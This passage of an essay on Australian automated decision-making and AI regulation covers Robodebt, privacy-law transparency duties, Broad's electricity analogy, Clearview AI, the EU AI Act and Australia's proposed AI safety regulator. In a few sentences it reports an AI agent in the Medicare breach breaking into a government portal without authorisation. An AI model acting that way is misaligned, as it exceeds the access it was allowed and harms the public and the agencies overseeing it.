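Broad told Gaffney that the system was "incredibly simple". She thought the harm came from dropping the check, which left the people who received the letters to do the department's job.

Some of those letters concerned payments from five to ten years earlier. Murray and colleagues point out that a recipient needed payslips from the period to show that a debt was wrong, which made many debts impossible to contest in practice. The woman in the example could have understood exactly how the formula produced her supposed debt of A$5,200 and still been unable to disprove it if the café she had worked for had closed and she had thrown away her payslips.

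The Royal Commission's findings largely support Broad's account. Murray and colleagues quote its conclusion that, in the online phase of the scheme, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, so the department issued debts based on wrong data without reviewing them. The department had matched data for years before Robodebt, but it had not previously left out the review.

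Her diagnosis is incomplete, because averaging was itself unlawful and an officer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the false debt of A$5,200. A useful check required evidence of what the person earned each fortnight. Someone also had to ask whether the law allowed the method. The Commission, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", criticised ministers and senior public servants for failures on that point.

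### Who can afford to appeal

A right of appeal is most useful to people with time, money and some confidence in dealing with officials. Broad's account of Robodebt supports this objection. She lists students, single parents, people on disability pensions and people who had been homeless among those who received the letters, and she said they had "different levels of capacity" to challenge a debt.

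The size of the debts made them harder to challenge. Victoria Legal Aid (2020) reported that 373,000 people were due refunds totalling A$721 million, or about A$1,900 each. That is a lot of money to someone on benefits, but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a department sends out 1,000 false debts of A$1,900 and loses all 100 appeals, it can still collect A$1.71 million from the 900 people who didn't appeal.

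Broad said that people successfully challenged many of the notices, but the scheme carried on until 2020. The department could cancel one person's debt and keep applying the formula to everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions on social security, so the next person to receive a notice had little chance of learning that someone had already won with the same argument. The Prime Minister of Australia accused the previous government's ministers of dismissing or ignoring repeated concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts.

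Getting the money back for everyone took the test case and a class action. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* put the 2020 class action settlement at more than A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In 2022 group members also received about A$112 million in settlement payments. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the applicants later appealed because further evidence had persuaded them that the settlement was not fair and reasonable.

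The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it provides A$475 million in further compensation, up to A$60 million to run the scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. People who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Anyone who missed the final registration date of 15 May 2026 will get nothing from the new settlement, so even compensation for Robodebt depends on people noticing a government message and acting on it in time.

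Appeals protect more people if the department has to prove a debt before it demands payment and has to reconsider similar cases when it loses one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended some steps towards this: that staff generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, that senior officials hear about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, and that the new tribunal publish its significant first-level decisions. It also asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

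### What Australian law requires now

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It said that wherever departments automate decisions, people should have a clear path to a review, and departments should disclose the automation on their websites and explain it in plain language. Departments should also open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Commission separately recommended considering whether to give a body the power to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. These recommendations cover much of what Broad had asked for in Adelaide, and add the route to review that her medicine label lacked.

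The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. But the Commission had asked the government only to "consider" a framework and an audit body, so the government could accept that advice without creating either.

Parliament's main change is to the Privacy Act, and it takes effect on 10 December 2026. It applies to government agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller organisations. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, gives three conditions. An organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be one that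 could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly. The program must also use personal information about that person.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone and what kinds they help people make. The duty extends well beyond machine learning and would cover a program as simple as Robodebt. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it can cover a spreadsheet with automated formulas, or software that recommends a decision to a manager who has the final say.

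The duty covers the ingredients on Broad's label but not the side effects, so a company need not say how accurate its software is or for whom it works badly. The duty also does little to help people challenge a decision. According to the OAIC's paper, it gives "no right to contestability or to request information", and organisations don't have to notify the people affected. The OAIC expects the disclosures to help people use rights they already have, such as complaining about discrimination or applying for judicial review. That may help a job applicant who didn't know that software had ranked her. It would probably have helped a Robodebt recipient less, because she already knew from the department's letter that it was using her tax records.

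Western Australia has gone further. Since 1 July 2026, bodies covered by its privacy law have had to tell people when they use personal information to automate significant decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let people ask for human intervention. The nurse could have used those rights against a letting agency if the law applied to it.

Disclosure by federal agencies has been poor so far. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish. For 74 per cent, the reviewers could not tell either way.

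The wider framework is still only a plan. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) said it was "considering" it. By July 2026 the government had given the Attorney-General the job of developing rules for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards.

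Meanwhile, departments have continued to automate decisions. In November 2025 the government made an assessment tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool decides how much support she qualifies for. iTnews reported that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and qualified for less support, and that the assessors who had met them could not override the result. People could appeal formally, and the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The government later allowed some corrections, but according to the independent MP Kate Chaney, they apply only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

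A similar dispute arose over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. A 2026 bill proposed to let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Before the bill passed, Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that it lacked adequate safeguards against wrong decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. By late August, the NDIS website had announced that Parliament had passed the new laws.

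Automation is hardest to reconcile with the existing rules of administrative law when a decision requires judgement. An official with discretion has to consider each case on its merits, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether a system might apply fixed criteria too inflexibly. A reviewer can correct a date of birth that a program got wrong, but if the program undervalues a disabled person's need for help at night, the reviewer has to form her own view of what that person needs. She can do so only if the law lets her replace the program's judgement with her own.

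Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 that would apply to the whole federal government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, allow people to override high-risk decisions, and give anyone affected a right to a fast review. The bill would meet more of Broad's demands than the Privacy Act does, but a private member's bill has little chance of becoming law without the government's support.

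## Who should set the rules: engineers, companies, communities or governments

Broad looks to laws and institutions because she doubts that good intentions are enough. In 2018, people in the technology industry were calling for a Hippocratic oath for computer scientists, modelled on the one in which doctors promise not to harm their patients. The idea made her uneasy. She told her Adelaide audience that medicine had still produced terrible scandals, although doctors had had their oath for many centuries.

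### Why an oath is not enough

One of her examples was the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers from the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama, most of them poor sharecroppers, and withheld penicillin even after it had become the standard cure. Her Australian example was the psychiatrist Harry Bailey, who used deep sleep therapy, putting patients into drug-induced comas. He gave them electroconvulsive therapy while they were unconscious, and some of them died.

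In Broad's view, the Tuskegee researchers had an ethical argument that knowledge of the disease would do more good than the study did harm. A doctor who has sworn to do no harm still has to decide what counts as harm, who may be exposed to it and how much good would outweigh it. People answer those questions differently, and the patients in both scandals were in a poor position to object.

The end of the Tuskegee study supports her, although it also shows that one person's conscience can help. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained to his superiors in the 1960s, but they continued the study. It stopped only after he took the story to the press in 1972. Two years later Congress required institutions that received federal money for research on people to set up committees to review it, so researchers had to satisfy a committee as well as their own consciences.

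Broad thinks the technology industry already has plenty of ethics but lacks accountability. She had worked in an office with meeting rooms named after virtues such as integrity and fearlessness, and many of her colleagues had chosen their jobs to do some good. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow had declared cyberspace independent of governments and predicted that it would govern itself through ethics and enlightened self-interest.

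In 2021 Gaffney suggested that Broad's description of the sector as "not morally deficient" looked tenuous after the excesses of recent years. Broad stood by it. She said that people at every level of a company ask whether a project is a good idea, but profit and shareholders' expectations weigh against such doubts. Unless something requires companies to consider anything else, they may choose not to. She wanted certain decisions "taken out of the hands of individual companies or individuals" and made by society.

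"Society" is a vague answer, though, and in practice it often means a government. Governments can do the same kind of damage as companies, even though they have no shareholders. The US government ran the Tuskegee study, and the Australian government ran Robodebt. Taking a decision away from a company improves the decision only if the new decision-maker has to listen to the people affected. Broad's best example of this is a small robot in a remote town.

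### Opie

Ngukurr is an Aboriginal community on the Roper River in the Northern Territory. According to the University of Queensland's *Opie visits Arnhem Land* (2018), most people there speak Kriol and identify with ten heritage languages, all of them endangered. Researchers from the university worked with the Ngukurr Language Centre on Opie, a robot that helps local language workers teach children. Opie is a simple frame around a tablet with language games on it. According to the university's *A social robot for the Ngukurr Language Centre*, the team built the games and stories from the Language Centre's own resources. Broad describes the robot as teaching "Ngukurr", which is the name of the place rather than a language.

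The researchers' first design was in white silicone, like a robot from science fiction. Broad told Gaffney that the community immediately said not to bring in a white robot. The team rebuilt Opie in wood and board, and local people, including the students, painted it. Community members then re-recorded the words and phrases in their own voices. A later version packed flat for travel in small aeroplanes and over rough roads.

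Broad said that the Language Centre owned and held all the data, and that the community decided how to use the robot, Opie. The community let Opie teach the children directly, while non-Indigenous educators could only be classroom aides. Broad attributes this trust partly to the community's control over the robot's design, introduction and upkeep.

There is little evidence that Opie worked. In early tests, language workers said the children found the games fun, which doesn't show that the children learned more. The university's article mentions that Opie would collect data on the children's progress but not who would own the data, so that detail relies on Broad's account.

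The idea has spread slowly. On Cape York Peninsula, three women live with three robots named Thirrimbithi, or "Echidna", which they are developing as home tutors in Mpakwithi. The Pama Language Centre's *Who is Thirrimbithi?* lists only four speakers of the language: the three women and a linguist. The university's robotics group supplied the underlying design, and the women are adapting it.

It is hard to see how a company could consult millions of users the way the university consulted Ngukurr, which has roughly a thousand residents. Consulting ten million users in groups of that size would take 10,000 consultations, and the groups would want different things. In Ngukurr, the Language Centre could speak for its community and could have sent the robot back. The university had a research grant and did not need to sell the same robot to a thousand other towns.

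Some of the Language Centre's powers could still work on a larger scale. A school authority could buy a commercial chatbot on condition that schools keep the pupils' data, choose the teaching material and can switch the product off. But the authority would have no say in how the company trained the underlying model. People on benefits have even less choice than the school. They cannot decline the welfare department's software, so they need other people to make rules on their behalf.

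### The lesson Broad takes from electricity

In an August 2022 essay for InnovationAus, an Australian technology policy publication, Broad hoped that people would no longer talk about "AI regulation" by 2030. She wanted them to stop using one term for chatbots, spam filters, facial recognition and everything else that automates a task with software, though she did not expect regulation itself to be finished by then.

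Her objection is partly practical. A government that wants to regulate "AI" first has to define it, and that argument could last a decade. Firms with harmless products will complain about being caught by rules meant for a few bad actors in risky settings. The delay helps whoever benefits from having no rules. Regulating police use of facial recognition instead can avoid most of these problems.

Broad's main comparison is with electricity. People first experimented with Leyden jars, an early device for storing charge, in the eighteenth century, and then tried electric shocks as a treatment for blindness, cancer and "hysteria". Most of this was quackery, but some of it, after research and safety testing, contributed to the pacemaker and the bionic ear. When electricity reached streets and homes, it electrocuted people and started fires. Licensed electricians, electrical engineers and line workers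 appeared, regulators restrained the early monopolies, and standards set the shape of plugs and sockets. Nobody now expects the same rules to cover a bionic ear and a kitchen socket, and electricians can't wire a hospital the way they wire a house.

Broad therefore disagrees with people who complain that technology law is a patchwork. She thinks the patchwork is a sign of growing expertise, and that trying to replace it with uniform rules only slows that growth.

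Broad's example is Clearview AI, an American company that collected more than three billion photographs from social media and public websites without asking permission and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. The Australian Federal Police had tried the tool. Regulators in several countries responded separately. Britain's regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Australia's privacy regulator found that it had broken national privacy rules, and in the United States Clearview agreed to stop selling to private companies. Broad predicted that further changes would come just as unevenly, with audits of data sets, certification businesses, and different rules for police, shops and private spaces. She hoped for an outright ban on facial recognition in schools and universities, which were trying it out for lunch purchases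 and exam supervision.

The patchwork of regulation produced several findings against Clearview but did not stop it from growing. A tribunal overturned the British fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, more than three years after the fine. Australia's privacy commissioner decided in 2024 to take no further action. That year the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million and put the company's collection at more than 30 billion photographs, about ten times the number in Broad's essay.

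Broad made three proposals to the Australian government. It should expand its grants for new technology to cover work on safety, standards and ways to verify what a system does, with priority for high-stakes uses such as facial recognition. It should adapt the best parts of the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies until Congress defunded it in 1995. And it should expand practical education for the people who manage these systems. She gave her own school as an example of such education, so she had an interest in the third proposal.

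All three would increase the number of people who can tell a good system from a bad one, but none would compel a company to do anything. Clearview ignored existing privacy rules, and better-trained engineers elsewhere would probably have done little to change that.

Kathy Reid, in *Review of 'Made by Humans'*, admired Broad's book but observed that it lays the groundwork for examining its questions without trying to answer them. She wanted a follow-up on the competing standards and frameworks for machine learning, and on what stops industry from adopting them. The essay partly provides this by describing the institutions a country would need and explaining why Broad expects many sets of rules. But it does not compare actual standards or say who should decide when two rules conflict or when no rule applies.

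### Gaps, speed and general-purpose models

John Howard, a policy researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs governance, not a 'plan for a plan'*, he argues that electricity became reliable because governments coordinated. Local authorities oversaw installation, states shaped the utility markets and national bodies wrote standards. He thinks fragmentation would have made safety uneven. He and Broad disagree less than it seems, because she also describes many bodies with different jobs, but she says little about what made their work fit together. She did tell Gaffney that standards differ between countries, which is "a pain for anyone traveling", but a gap between two regulators can be much worse than an incompatible plug.

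The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* identifies such a gap. Privacy, consumer and workplace laws all apply to AI in some way, but none of them lets a regulator screen DNA that someone has designed with an AI model and then had printed. However, the article's remedy is quite close to Broad's approach. It proposes rules for the companies and machines that turn digital designs into physical DNA. Well-chosen rules can fill gaps in existing laws, provided that someone has the job of looking for those gaps.

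Speed is a harder problem for Broad. She told Gaffney that she hoped the field would look very different in a hundred years, not ten. According to the Institute's article, developers release major upgrades every few weeks, while an Australian consultation takes months. Her figure of 250 years somewhat exaggerates how slowly people learned to handle electricity, because hardly anyone had a supply for the first century. British engineers published rules for preventing fires from electric lighting in 1882, when public supply was just beginning. Australia was slower. Howard dates the first electric street lights in Tamworth, New South Wales, to 1888 and the national standards body to 1922, 34 years later. A rule about wire thickness also stays useful for decades, whereas a test designed for one model may be little use for its successor.

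Broad's essay also appeared three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of her examples were products with a single purpose, which a regulator could sort by sector. General-purpose models are harder to sort because they can do unrelated things, such as tutoring a child, writing software or, in the case of the Medicare agent, breaking into a government portal. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), from Australians for AI Safety, publicised a survey in which 80 per cent of experts rated the government's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate. The survey comes from a campaign group and records opinions, but the Medicare breach ten months later was an unauthorised action of this kind.

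The electricity comparison offers a way to deal with this, although Broad does not draw it out. She describes electricity as infrastructure, as an input to other products and as a service. Power stations have their own safety rules, which apply whatever customers plug in and don't replace the rules for toasters and hospitals. A general-purpose model is more like the power station, so a government could set security and testing rules for the model and still leave its use in schools or hospitals to people who understand those settings.

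### What Europe and Australia have done

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, looks like the kind of law Broad distrusts because it covers every sector under a single definition of AI. She told Gaffney in 2021, when it was still a draft, that it would not solve the problems. Its details are closer to her view than its title suggests. The Act sorts systems mainly by their use, and it separately bans building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. It classes software that monitors students for cheating during exams as high-risk, which brings strict duties but not a ban like the one she hoped for on facial recognition. Makers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025.

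The Act has also run into the trouble she expected from broad rules, because Europe wrote the law before it had the detailed expertise to apply it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ruled out a general AI law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field and set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise the regulators. In CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia*, the Actuaries Institute had objected to an earlier proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails" because they lacked the detail practitioners would need to apply them confidently. It preferred a broad menu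 of measures to a single set for everyone.

The plan resembles Broad's patchwork, and the Institute partly resembles the technology assessment body she proposed, but there is no evidence that her essay influenced either. The plan also lacked much of the investment in expertise that she thought a patchwork needed. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, put the Institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years, a little over A$7 million a year. Singapore's equivalent gets about A$11 million a year. Two other legal scholars, Bello y Villarino and Fraser, in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that the government seemed to expect courts, agencies and businesses to work out for themselves how to fit old laws to the new technology.

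The plan lasted about seven months in its original form. In July 2026 the prime minister announced national standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027. Computer Weekly reported that he said the government had until then worked sector by sector, and that Australia would be the first country to address the issues in a single national framework. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, describes a framework that would make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and would also protect artists whose work companies want for training. Broad's complaint about the term "AI" applies rather well here, because an engineer who understands water cooling has no special insight into copyright.

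After the Medicare breach the government went further, announcing in November a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that breach their safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers of the most advanced models would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing how they manage safety and security. If Parliament passes these laws, Australia will have something like the power-station arrangement, with one regulator for the models and the existing regulators for many of their uses. Broad's argument for specialised rules still holds for those uses, but her confidence that a patchwork would develop well enough by itself looks misplaced for the models.

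### A new kind of inspector

Information Age reported that Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, had questioned the November plan. The plan depends on people who can test advanced models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" he asked. He also asked how anyone would know they were capable of the job. Broad had raised the same problem in 2022 when she called for new professions.

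One candidate for such a profession is the outside evaluator, who tests a company's AI models without being on its staff. METR, a non-profit, does this kind of work. The job is somewhat like that of the examiners regulators send into large banks.

Like the electrical inspectors in Broad's history, these evaluators check other people's work for a living and have the expertise to do it. But electricians need a licence, which they can lose, and the law requires people to use them for certain jobs, while no one licenses AI evaluators. The law also gives bank examiners access to banks, whereas outside evaluators generally need a company's agreement to test its models. The Australian proposal would partly address this by penalising companies that refuse independent checks. It would still need an answer to Ralson's question, because a regulator could force a company to accept checks and have nobody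 qualified to do them.
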